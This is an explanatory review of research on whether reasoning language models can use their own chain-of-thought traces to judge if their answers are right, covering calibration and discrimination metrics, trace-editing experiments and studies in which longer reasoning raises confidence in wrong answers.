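# Can a language model use its own reasoning trace to judge whether its answer is right?

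## What would it take for a reasoning trace to help a model judge its own answer?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before giving a final answer. Developers usually train it to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its final answer is right. The working is called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, "trace" for short. According to OpenAI's developer guide to its reasoning models, a trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands (a token is a word or a piece of one). In a typical trace for a mathematics problem, the model tries a method, reaches a number, checks it another way, and sometimes finds a mismatch and starts again.

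Some of that text looks like evidence about whether the answer is right. A trace in which two methods give the same answer seems more reassuring than one in which the model switches between three answers before picking one. It is less obvious that the model can use this evidence when a person asks how sure it is, or when it has to decide whether to answer.

A self-assessment is any judgement a model makes about whether its own answer is correct. The simplest is verbal confidence, where a user asks how sure the model is and it replies with a number or a phrase such as "fairly likely". Researchers can also show the model its answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and measure the probability the model gives to "true". Or the model can abstain, meaning it declines to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know".

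Researchers can also measure confidence without a follow-up question, by computing it from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. This token-probability confidence needs careful interpretation after a long trace, because the model may have settled on an answer well before writing it down. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracked it in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text, on visual mathematics problems. The probability of the eventual answer rose through the trace at much the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong.

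*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for this research before reasoning models existed. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer questions, then showed each model its own answer and asked whether it was true. When the largest model gave "true" a probability above 50%, the answer was far more likely to be right than its answers overall. Without worked examples in the prompt, the probabilities tended to be near 50% and matched the real success rate poorly, but adding examples improved the match.

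### Answer first, judge second

In the cleanest experiments, the model gets a question, writes a trace and gives an answer. It then sees the question and answer again, with or without the trace, and states how confident it is, judges the answer true or false, or chooses whether to abstain. The answer is the same in both versions, so a reliable difference between them must come from seeing the trace.

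*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) borrows a two-step design from animal experiments. In those experiments, a rodent smells a mixture of odours and goes left or right depending on which one dominates. It then either waits for a delayed reward or leaves to start a new trial, and its willingness to wait is taken as a measure of its confidence. In Kumaran's version, the model answers a question and then rates its confidence in a separate prompt. Neither prompt mentions what comes next. Later, the model sees its answer, along with the trace if it is a reasoning model, and chooses to commit or abstain. Committing sends the answer to an imaginary user, and abstaining replaces it with "I don't know". Because the model rates its confidence before any mention of abstaining, Kumaran could compare the rating both with whether the answer was correct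 and with the later choice.

When a model goes back to judge its answer, it is closer to reading its reasoning trace than to remembering it. Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that language models typically have no explicit way to tell tokens they wrote from tokens someone else supplied. A chat format labels the turns, but the labels are also text, and anyone who can edit the input can put another model's words under them.

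Commercial systems also differ in whether a model can see its earlier reasoning. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 did not see the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, but the GPT-5.6 models do. The raw reasoning is hidden from the user in both cases. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a page of developer documentation, Claude can build on its earlier reasoning if the developer's software sends it back. If a conversation moves to a model that cannot read the earlier reasoning, the system drops it. When a user asks "are you sure?", the model may or may not have access to the trace behind the earlier answer, and the user usually cannot tell whether it does.

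### Scoring a self-assessment

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. Its calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence, is perfect. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. To compute it, we sort the answers into bins by confidence, then average the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, giving larger bins more weight. Here all 100 answers fall into one bin with a gap of zero, so the ECE is zero.

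Yet this confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust, because it does not rank right answers above wrong ones. The ability to do so is called discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. When every answer has a confidence of 0.7, all comparisons are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

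The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If a model gives a confidence of 0.7 to each of 100 answers and 70 are right, each right answer contributes (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and each wrong one contributes 0.7² = 0.49, for an average of 0.21.

Now suppose the traces contain a cue, such as a switch to a different answer near the end. The cue flags 40 of the 100 answers, and only 16 of those are right. Of the other 60, 54 are right. A model that uses the cue can assign a confidence of 0.4 to the flagged answers and 0.9 to the rest. Its ECE is still zero, but its Brier score drops to 0.15. There are 70 × 30 = 2,100 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,296 of those pairs, the same confidence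 in 708, and the lower confidence in 96, which gives an AUROC of about 0.79. The model could also abstain on the 40 flagged answers. Its accuracy on the other 60 would be 90%, but it would withhold 16 right answers.

| Confidence the model states | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 if flagged, 0.9 if not | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 if flagged, 0.95 if not | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
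| 0.95 for every answer | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The model that gives ratings of 0.90 and 0.95 is badly overconfident and has a worse Brier score than the one that always gives 0.7, but it ranks answers as well as the model that gives 0.4 and 0.9. AUROC is unaffected by a general tendency towards high or low ratings, an advantage that *Measuring metacognitive performance*, a paper on human confidence judgements, also describes. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) chose AUROC in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* for much the same reason, because verbal confidence is often on the wrong scale but still puts answers in a useful order. A developer with a set of marked answers can correct the scale afterwards, but this correction cannot separate answers that all received the same rating. Discrimination is therefore better evidence of whether a model draws on its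 trace, and a good ECE alone is weak evidence.

### From a cue in the trace to a better judgement

The model that says 0.95 every time may have written exactly the same traces as the one that says 0.4 and 0.9. The cue was there and it made no difference. So the statement that a trace "helps" a model judge its answer runs together three claims:

1. The trace contains information about correctness beyond what the question and the answer already give.
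2. A given reader can extract that information. A reader here is anything that takes the trace as input: a person, a trained classifier, another model, or the same model on a second pass.
3. The model acts on the information when it states a confidence or decides whether to abstain.

The word "beyond" in the first claim matters because hard questions produce more wrong answers and probably longer traces, so trace length could predict errors without adding information beyond what the question provides. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) developed a test for this kind of problem while studying grammatical information inside language models. They train one predictor on a baseline alone and another on the baseline plus the material under study, then subtract the first score from the second. For traces, the baseline would be the question and answer. Comparing a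 predictor that sees only the trace with one that sees only the question and answer would not be enough, because the trace might score worse on its own but still improve the prediction by adding information the question and answer lack.

There is a catch, however. A mathematics question and a proposed answer already settle between them whether the answer is right. A reader with unlimited computing power could simply solve the problem, and the trace would tell it nothing new. Traces can inform only readers with limits, which in practice means all of them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build those limits into the definition of information. They begin with the set of predictors available to a reader. The reader's uncertainty, H, is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the set can reach, where the penalty is minus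 the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Usable information is the amount by which some extra input lowers H. With the baseline that Hewitt and colleagues added, the first claim says that this quantity is above zero for some realistic reader:

I(trace → correctness | question, answer) = H(correctness | question, answer) − H(correctness | question, answer, trace)

If a reader knows only that 70% of the 100 answers are right, its uncertainty about whether a given answer is right is 0.88 bits. Spotting the cue lowers that to an average of 0.67 bits, so the cue provides about 0.21 bits of information per answer. A reader that cannot pick the cue out of several thousand tokens gains nothing from the same text.

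Xu and colleagues illustrate the point with intercepted encrypted messages. In the classical sense, the messages carry a great deal of information about an opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them. Someone without that computing power learns nothing from them. Decryption makes the information usable even though, on the classical account, processing a message can never add information to it. A trace may help in a similar way by laying out steps in which a reader can find a mistake that the answer alone would have hidden. It may also make the mistake harder to find by surrounding it with many paragraphs of checking.

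How well a model can judge an answer from its trace also depends on the instruction it is given. Del and colleagues used a second pass over complete traces from three open reasoning models to rate confidence in the answers, under three different instructions. In mathematics, the AUROC was 0.74 with an instruction to check the steps, 0.70 with one to simply give a confidence, and 0.68 with one to focus on hedging and expressions of certainty. The traces were identical, so their contents cannot explain the differences. The exact gaps deserve little weight because one of the three mathematics sets has only 60 problems and gives noisy scores, but the hedging instruction also scored lowest in the sciences and the humanities.

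Loose talk about models "knowing" things often goes wrong in the step from the second claim to the third. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the traces of six reasoning models wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new approach. At the end of each piece that contained an intermediate answer, they recorded the model's internal activations. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to predict whether that answer was right. The probe's AUROC was above 0.7 in most cases, and its ECE was 0.10 or lower in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. The models often kept reasoning after reaching a right answer. When the researchers let the probe decide when to stop, they saved up to 24% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. They concluded that the models encode whether an answer is correct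 but "fail to exploit it".

That is decent evidence that a probe can extract information about correctness that the model doesn't fully use. But the probe was trained on answers that researchers had already marked right or wrong, and the model doesn't have those labels while it reasons. The experiment also tested when to stop reasoning, which is a different task from stating confidence afterwards.

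In a related distinction from philosophy, *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats carrying information and being usable by the system as separate requirements on an internal state, and offers successful probing as a simple test of both. But a model may not use all the information it could use. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) relays the standard objection that a probe can reach high accuracy on information the model never uses. Elazar and colleagues proposed a more direct test in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which removes the information and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. The equivalent test for a trace would be to delete or alter the suspected cue, keep the question and answer the same, and check whether the second decision changes.

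A model can even write down the relevant fact and not act on it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) deals with questions that leave out something needed for a unique answer. A model may recognise the omission while reasoning but still give an unsupported answer. The third claim then fails, even though a casual human reader could extract the information from the trace.

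### When reasoning changes the answer as well

Reasoning models often state more accurate confidence than models that answer directly. The main confound in studying this is that reasoning changes the answers as well as the model's judgement of them, so the improvement may not come from better self-assessment.

A trace can make a model's confidence look more accurate without helping the model judge its answers. If a model reports 0.7 confidence in every answer, and gets 50 of 100 questions right without a trace and 70 with one, the trace reduces its ECE from 0.20 to zero and its Brier score from 0.29 to 0.21. Both scores improve only because more answers are right, since the model's confidence is still 0.7 whether an answer is right or wrong.

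AUROC would have stayed at 0.5 in this case, but the problem can affect it too. Fleming and Lau, in *How to measure metacognition* (2014), explain why with an extreme case from psychology. A person who guesses blindly between two options is right half the time by luck, and introspection cannot separate the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. How well confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones therefore depends partly on how well the person does the task. *HMeta-d*, which presents a statistical method for estimating the quality of confidence ratings, also warns that AUROC "is affected by type 1 performance", meaning performance on the task itself.

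The effect could also make reasoning models look worse at judging their answers. If the trace corrects mistakes the model would have given low confidence but leaves those it would have given high confidence, the remaining errors are harder to detect. AUROC may then fall even though the model's ability to judge any particular answer hasn't changed.

Psychologists correct for task performance by dividing meta-d′ by d′, as *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes. d′ measures how well the subject does the task, and meta-d′ measures how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The calculation relies on assumptions about the distribution of the underlying evidence that suit a choice between two stimuli better than a free-form answer to a mathematics problem.

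Holding the answer fixed avoids most of this. If the model judges the same 100 answers with and without their traces, answer accuracy is 70% in both conditions and only the judgements can differ. Experimenters still have to control how much new reasoning the model can do while judging, because a model that can solve the problem again can judge the old answer without using the old trace.

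## Is a model's confidence more accurate after it has reasoned?

A model's confidence is usually more accurate after it has reasoned, at least for verbal confidence. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets, and reported better calibration for the reasoning model in 33 of the 36 comparisons. It is harder to show that the trace itself caused the improvement, rather than a change in the answers.

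### Reasoning models and their counterparts

All the models had roughly 32 billion parameters. Yoon and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and QwQ with Qwen2.5-Instruct because all four share a base model. They also compared GLM-Z1 with GLM-4, and EXAONE-Deep with EXAONE-3.5. Qwen3 can run with its reasoning switched on or off, so they compared its two modes.

Every model got the same prompt, with instructions to work out an answer, assess its confidence in that answer, and pick one of ten labels, from "almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9–1.0). R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1 rarely assessed their confidence on their own, so the researchers added a sentence to the end of these models' traces to begin the assessment.

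Two of the datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain short factual questions. The other four are mathematics and non-mathematics selections from SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, both hard multiple-choice benchmarks. The factual questions are more useful for comparison because reasoning does little to help a model recall a fact. On SuperGPQA's mathematics questions, EXAONE-Deep got 57% right and EXAONE-3.5 got 34%, so much of the improvement in the Brier score could come from better answers. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen2.5-Instruct had similar accuracy, 72.7% and 71.8%, but their ECEs were 0.042 and 0.129.

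GLM-Z1 answered 57% of NonambigQA questions correctly, against 64% for GLM-4, but it had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). Higher accuracy therefore cannot explain its better confidence estimates. However, two models with similar accuracy may get different questions wrong, and one model's mistakes may be easier to spot than the other's.

In all three exceptions, the non-reasoning model had the higher AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Yoon and colleagues traced them to a hint in the format. If a non-reasoning model's answer was not among the options, it picked the closest one and lowered its confidence from 95% to 85%. The full results contain a fourth exception if ECE is counted too, on MMLU-Pro mathematics, where R1-Distill-Qwen had a higher ECE (0.105) than Qwen2.5-Instruct (0.094). The reasoning model was therefore better on all three measures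 in 32 of 36 comparisons.

The Qwen3 comparison should be the most informative, because the weights are the same with reasoning on and off. But the main results seem to contain a copying error. The figures for Qwen3 with reasoning on match QwQ's to three decimal places in every column, on all six datasets. Yoon and colleagues also ran versions in which models gave only the verbal label or only a number, and in those Qwen3's figures differ from QwQ's. With labels only, switching reasoning on cut Qwen3's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778. Its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.2%.

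These extra runs also help show how much discrimination improves. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA for the non-reasoning model, then the reasoning model.

| Models compared | Label with range | Label only | Number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.769 → 0.782 | 0.756 → 0.762 | 0.735 → 0.806 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 0.713 → 0.777 | 0.782 → 0.832 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.749 → 0.763 | 0.760 → 0.805 | 0.688 → 0.841 |
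| Qwen3, reasoning off → on | 0.650 → 0.807 (doubtful) | 0.673 → 0.778 | 0.739 → 0.808 |

AUROC rises in every cell, so the direction of the effect looks fairly secure, but its size depends heavily on how the researchers asked for confidence. For R1-Distill-Qwen, the gain in the main format is only 0.013, less than the roughly 0.02 by which its AUROC varied when they redrew the sample of questions. When it ran with its recommended sampling settings instead of always choosing the most likely token, its AUROC was 0.767 and its advantage disappeared. Calibration improved less consistently than AUROC. When the models gave bare numbers on NonambigQA, all four reasoning models had a higher AUROC than their counterparts, but three had an ECE that was no better.

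None of this applies to confidence measured from token probabilities. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, also switched Qwen3's reasoning on and off. In the 8-billion-parameter version, right answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones when reasoning was off, but lower probabilities when it was on. Kumaran found a milder version of the same pattern. In non-reasoning models, a measure based on token probabilities was consistently better than verbal confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, but in reasoning models, verbal confidence was better in four of seven comparisons.

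### Cutting the trace short

If models draw on their traces when they state their confidence, that confidence should become more accurate as the trace goes on. To test this, Yoon and colleagues cut traces off at every 10% of their tokens, from 0% to 100%, and had the model immediately give an answer and its confidence. They used the factual datasets, where stopping early makes the answers only slightly less accurate.

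In one example, the researchers ask R1-Distill-Qwen which Athenian reformer set up the Council of 500. Wherever they interrupt its reasoning, it gives the correct answer, Cleisthenes. Its confidence rises when the reasoning includes a supporting detail, falls when Pericles comes up as an alternative, and recovers once the reasoning rules him out. This is a single case, but it shows that a model's confidence can change during reasoning even when its answer doesn't.

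To measure the trend, the researchers fitted a straight line to each score across the cuts. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen's AUROC rose by about 0.008 with each further tenth of the trace, and GLM-Z1's by 0.026. Calibration also improved steadily in the reasoning models, except for Qwen3's ECE, which had no significant trend. The non-reasoning models mostly showed no trend, and in a few cases their confidence became less accurate as they went on.

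However, GLM-Z1's accuracy on TriviaQA did rise, by about 0.9 percentage points with each tenth of the trace, or around nine points over the whole trace. Some of the improvement in its confidence may therefore have come from changing its answers.

Yoon and colleagues also made the models think for longer by adding "Wait," to the end of finished traces, but this did not reliably improve the Brier score on NonambigQA. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) used the same technique on the same model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and saw large gains. On factual questions, the AUROC of its verbal confidence rose from 0.66 with no reasoning to 0.84 with a budget of about 220 tokens, while accuracy barely changed (51% and 53%).

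The two results are compatible. Podolak and Verma started from no reasoning, and much of their gain came within the first few hundred tokens, whereas Yoon and colleagues added thinking after the model had finished. In some other experiments, larger reasoning budgets have made confidence less accurate. Podolak and Verma's figures are rough because their test set had only 270 questions.

A model can carry information about whether its answer is correct without expressing it, so their conclusion that a model has no confidence it can use until it has written out some alternatives is too strong.

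### Taking parts of the trace out

Yoon and colleagues tested which parts of a trace matter by editing R1-Distill-Qwen's traces, giving them back to the model, and having it state its answer and confidence again. One edit removed the passage in which the model assesses its own confidence. Another removed hedging words such as "I think" and "maybe". A third removed alternatives and backtracking, leaving only the steps that led straight to the final answer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made the second and third edits. In the last condition, the model had no trace.

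| Trace given to the model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without talk about confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 | 49.4% | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedging words | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 | 50.0% | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 | 50.0% | 0.341 | 0.728 |
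| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 | 45.7% | 0.359 | 0.618 |

On TriviaQA, removing the alternatives and backtracking from the trace lowers AUROC from 0.782 to 0.734, about halfway to the 0.689 with no trace. ECE rises sharply, to slightly above its value with no trace. Removing the explicit talk about confidence makes little difference. Yoon and colleagues concluded that accurate confidence comes mainly from exploratory thinking about the question, and much less from reasoning about confidence itself.

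The NonambigQA results fit that conclusion less well. AUROC is higher without alternatives and backtracking (0.728) than without the confidence assessment (0.718). Also, GPT-4.1 received only the part of each trace before the confidence assessment, so the traces it edited probably lacked the assessment too. If so, the right comparison is with the second row of the table, not the first. Removing alternatives and backtracking then lowers AUROC by 0.029 on TriviaQA and raises it by 0.010 on NonambigQA, while ECE still rises sharply on both. These passages seem to reduce the model's overconfidence, but the evidence that they help it tell right answers from wrong ones is weak.

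Removing the hedging words made the model more overconfident but better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On TriviaQA it rated its confidence in almost every answer at either 95% or 65%. To illustrate with invented counts, suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 73 right. It rates 62 answers at 95%, of which 58 are right, and the other 38 at 65%, of which only 15 are right. The ECE is 0.11, mostly because 65% is much too high for answers that are right 39% of the time. The AUROC is 0.82 because most of the right answers are in the upper group and most of the wrong ones are in the lower group. The measured values were close to these, with an ECE of 0.109 and an AUROC of 0.837.

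Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to the model using only two ratings, but the model must also have separated right answers from wrong ones better than it did with the hedging left in. If higher ratings go with a larger share of right answers, merging neighbouring ratings lowers AUROC, because it creates ties.

One possible reason is that hedging is an unreliable sign of whether an answer is correct, and R1-Distill-Qwen was giving it too much weight. Another is that GPT-4.1's edits added information. In one published example, the original trace includes a hedged statement that the Order of the Elephant "is associated with Denmark". The edited version removes the hedge, and the statement is true. GPT-4.1 can presumably answer many trivia questions correctly. If it removed doubt more thoroughly from true statements than from false ones, its edits would have helped R1-Distill-Qwen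 distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

The researchers checked the edits by hand. Of 100 traces edited to remove hedging, 91 had no hedging left and were otherwise faithful to the original. All 100 traces checked for the third edit passed. But reading traces one at a time is unlikely to reveal whether the edits treated true and false statements slightly differently.

Yoon and colleagues also showed non-reasoning models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's slow, exploratory thinking and asked them to reason the same way. All three scores improved for all three models on both factual datasets. GLM-4 improved the most, with its ECE on TriviaQA falling from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rising from 0.631 to 0.796. This suggests that the style of reasoning helps even without the special training.

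The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the slow-thinking examples, because the baseline was a two-step prompt that generally gave lower AUROC than the single prompt in the main experiment. With that single prompt, Qwen2.5-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.720 on NonambigQA. The two-step prompt lowered it to 0.658, and adding the examples raised it only to 0.696.

### The answer changes too

In the no-trace condition, R1-Distill-Qwen generates a new answer to the question. Its accuracy on TriviaQA falls from 72.7% to 69.7%, so at least 3 in every 100 answers changed, and probably more, since some changes will have cancelled out. The model may therefore be rating different answers when it gives a confidence of 0.95 with the trace and 0.65 without it.

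Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, set out a distinction that makes the problem clearer. They train models to state one confidence before thinking and another afterwards, and they point out that the two ratings estimate different things:

- before thinking: P(right | question)
- after thinking: P(right | question, trace, answer)

If a model gets a certain question right in 70% of attempts, the best confidence rating it can give before reasoning is 0.7 every time. After reasoning, it can rate attempts that went well higher than attempts that went badly. The baseline for measuring what the trace adds is P(right | question, answer), the probability that the same answer is right given only the question and the answer. Yoon and colleagues' no-trace condition does not provide this baseline.

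*The Cost of Reasoning* suggests that reasoning can greatly affect how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, just by changing the answers. The researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B whether its own answer was correct and recorded the probability of "yes". By their definition of the measure, the model saw the image, the question and the answer, but not the trace. They scored how well these probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is a random order and 1 is a perfect one. When the model had reasoned before answering, the score rose from 0.473 to 0.557 on visual mathematics and fell from 0.709 to 0.314 on identifying cat and dog breeds. The model did not see the trace in either condition, so the differences must come from the answers.

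A model can rate its confidence before and after answering, so that both ratings concern the same answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared such ratings using 1,800 samples in each subject area. The later ratings were better calibrated and more predictive of correctness in nearly all settings. The gains were mostly modest and were largest in mathematics, where working through a problem can expose difficulties that are not apparent from the question. However, the later rating benefits from both the working and the answer, and this comparison cannot separate their effects.

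Some evidence suggests that solving a problem and rating confidence in the answer can interfere with each other. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), models either rated their chance of answering correctly without solving the problem, or solved it and rated their confidence in the same response. For each case, the researchers averaged the models' internal activations to find a direction that separates high stated confidence from low, and another that separates high accuracy from low. The two directions partly agreed when the models only rated themselves, but pointed in opposing ways when they solved and rated together. This result concerns internal activations, so it doesn't show that the ratings in Yoon and colleagues' experiments were worse than they appear. But it is a reason not to assume that a model makes good use of its solution when it rates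 its confidence at the end.

### The same answer with and without its trace

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) held the answer fixed. It collected answers and traces from reasoning models, then asked a range of models to judge whether each answer was correct, with or without the trace. The judging models had to give a verdict immediately, so they could not write out a new solution first. In some tests, the judge was the model that had produced the answer.

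Qwen3-8B judged its own answers to Natural Questions (NQ), a set of factual questions, less accurately when it was given the reasoning trace. Only 23.2% of the answers were right. The model accepted 57.8% of all the answers without the trace and 88.0% with it, and the share of its judgments that were correct fell from 58.2% to 33.2%.

Agreement can be misleading when most answers are right or most are wrong, so the shares of right and wrong answers accepted are shown separately below. These shares are calculated from the published percentages. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a stronger model that judged the same Qwen3-8B answers.

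| Judge and dataset | Trace shown? | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, NQ | No | 84% | 50% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, NQ | Yes | 96% | 86% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | No | 76% | 40% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Yes | 100% | 87% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, NQ | No | 91% | 29% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, NQ | Yes | 56% | 8% | 84% |

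On GSM8K, the trace raises Qwen3-8B's agreement from 75% to 95%, but a judge that accepted every answer would score 94%, because 94% of the answers were right. With the trace, Qwen3-8B accepts nearly all the right answers and also 87% of the wrong ones, though only about 30 answers were wrong. On NQ, the trace makes Claude Sonnet 4.5 much stricter. This raises its agreement because most of the answers are wrong, but it also rejects many more of the right ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 gives better evidence that a judge can use a trace, because the gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong NQ answers widened from 46 to 52 percentage points.

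The trace did not consistently harm Qwen3-8B's judgment. In another set of NQ results, where 36.6% of its answers were right, the trace raised the share of answers it accepted from 53.7% to 61.7%, but its verdicts were correct about as often with the trace (63.3%) as without it (63.4%). When the model gave its verdict straight after answering, in the same conversation, 63.2% of its verdicts were correct. The trace lowered verdict accuracy from 64.6% to 61.3% for Qwen3-14B and raised it from 55.4% to 57.9% for Qwen3-32B. In these results, the models' own traces made little difference to how well they judged their answers.

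Tu and colleagues also edited the traces to see what the judges were reacting to. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as one giving the length of the Earth's orbit. Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91% to 61% when the statements were at the start of the trace, but only to 86% when they were at the end. Since the statements have no bearing on whether the answer is right, the model was reacting at least partly to how well the trace read.

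A second fixed-answer experiment, in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested token-probability confidence. The researchers took Qwen3-VL-8B's traces for questions about images, masked every mention of the final answer, and measured the probability of that same answer again. The ranking score was 0.141 with the full trace, 0.475 with the mentions masked, and only 0.210 with the same number of random tokens masked. Repeating the answer in the trace had made it look probable whether or not it was right. The effect was less clear in visual mathematics, where masking random tokens also did a lot of damage, perhaps because it broke up the working.

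Verbal confidence can also change when the trace stays the same. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave a model partial traces and asked for its confidence, either with the problem alone or with extra context around it. For the same traces, the model's confidence was lower on average without the extra context. A comparison of confidence with and without the trace therefore has to keep the rest of the prompt constant.

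Tu and colleagues' judges gave only yes-or-no verdicts. No published study seems to have run the same experiment with graded confidence, where a reasoning model rates its confidence in its own fixed answer once with the trace and once without. Neither Kumaran nor Del and colleagues tested the reasoning models without their traces.

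## When does more reasoning make confidence less accurate?

More reasoning makes confidence less accurate when it makes a model more confident without improving its answers. This is clearest when the model cannot answer a factual question from memory, or when confidence is computed from token probabilities. Calibration usually improves on problems where extra reasoning leads to better answers. Yoon and colleagues mostly compared pairs of different models, but other researchers have varied how long a single model reasons. Many developers provide a setting for this, such as a thinking budget that limits the number of reasoning tokens.

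### Guessing how sure the experts are

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. They showed the model statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports with the confidence labels removed, and had it guess whether each had been labeled low, medium, high or very high confidence. In a second task, the model guessed how strongly an international cancer agency rated the evidence that various substances and exposures cause cancer.

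The researchers turned the labels into numbers, from 0 for low to 3 for very high, and compared the model's average with the experts'. On the climate statements, the model's overconfidence rose from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. On the cancer ratings, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate labels rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget.

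"Overconfident" has an unusual meaning here, because the correct answer is itself a level of confidence. Suppose the IPCC has low confidence in a statement about future rainfall, and the model guesses "high". The model has overestimated the scientific support for the statement, but it may be unsure of its guess. The researchers would have had to ask it how likely "high" was to be the right label to learn whether it was overconfident about its own answer. Their result shows that a few hundred tokens of reasoning led one model to rate the scientific support for statements higher than the experts did, but it isn't evidence about how well the model judges its own answers.

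### Growing surer of a wrong answer

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked models to rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 100. They ran OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning depth on five sets of questions, and averaged the results over the two models.

Overall, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high reasoning depth raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, where the models already did fairly well, neither changed much. The exception was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which every model in the study scored below 40%. Deeper reasoning raised accuracy there only slightly and raised ECE much more.

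Much of this pattern could arise because a model that hardly varies its confidence looks better calibrated when it gets more answers right. Mei and colleagues found signs of this in all four reasoning models they tested. Across datasets, the correlation between accuracy and ECE ranged from −0.69 for Claude to −1 for Gemini. But the models' confidence did change with deeper reasoning. More of their ratings fell between 85% and 100%, and answers rated at 90% to 95% were right less often.

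The researchers then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every depth. On these, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude between low and high depth. When every answer is wrong, accuracy is zero in every confidence bin, so the gap in each bin is just the confidence:

ECE = average of |0 − confidence| = average confidence

So o3-mini's average confidence in these wrong answers rose by 7 points. Mei and colleagues point out that people also tend to become more confident when they have more time to think, even if their answers stay the same.

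A model can become more confident in its wrong answers and still be better calibrated overall. Suppose it answers 100 questions at low reasoning depth, gets 60 right, and reports 0.80 confidence in every answer. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20. At high depth, it corrects 15 of its mistakes and reports 0.87 confidence in every answer, so it gets 75 right and its ECE falls to 0.12. But on the 25 questions it got wrong both times, ECE rises from 0.80 to 0.87.

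Mei and colleagues analyzed the change in confidence only for wrong answers, and they measured calibration but not discrimination, so we can't tell from their results whether the ratings became less informative. If confidence also rose by 7 points on questions the model got right at every depth, the model would separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

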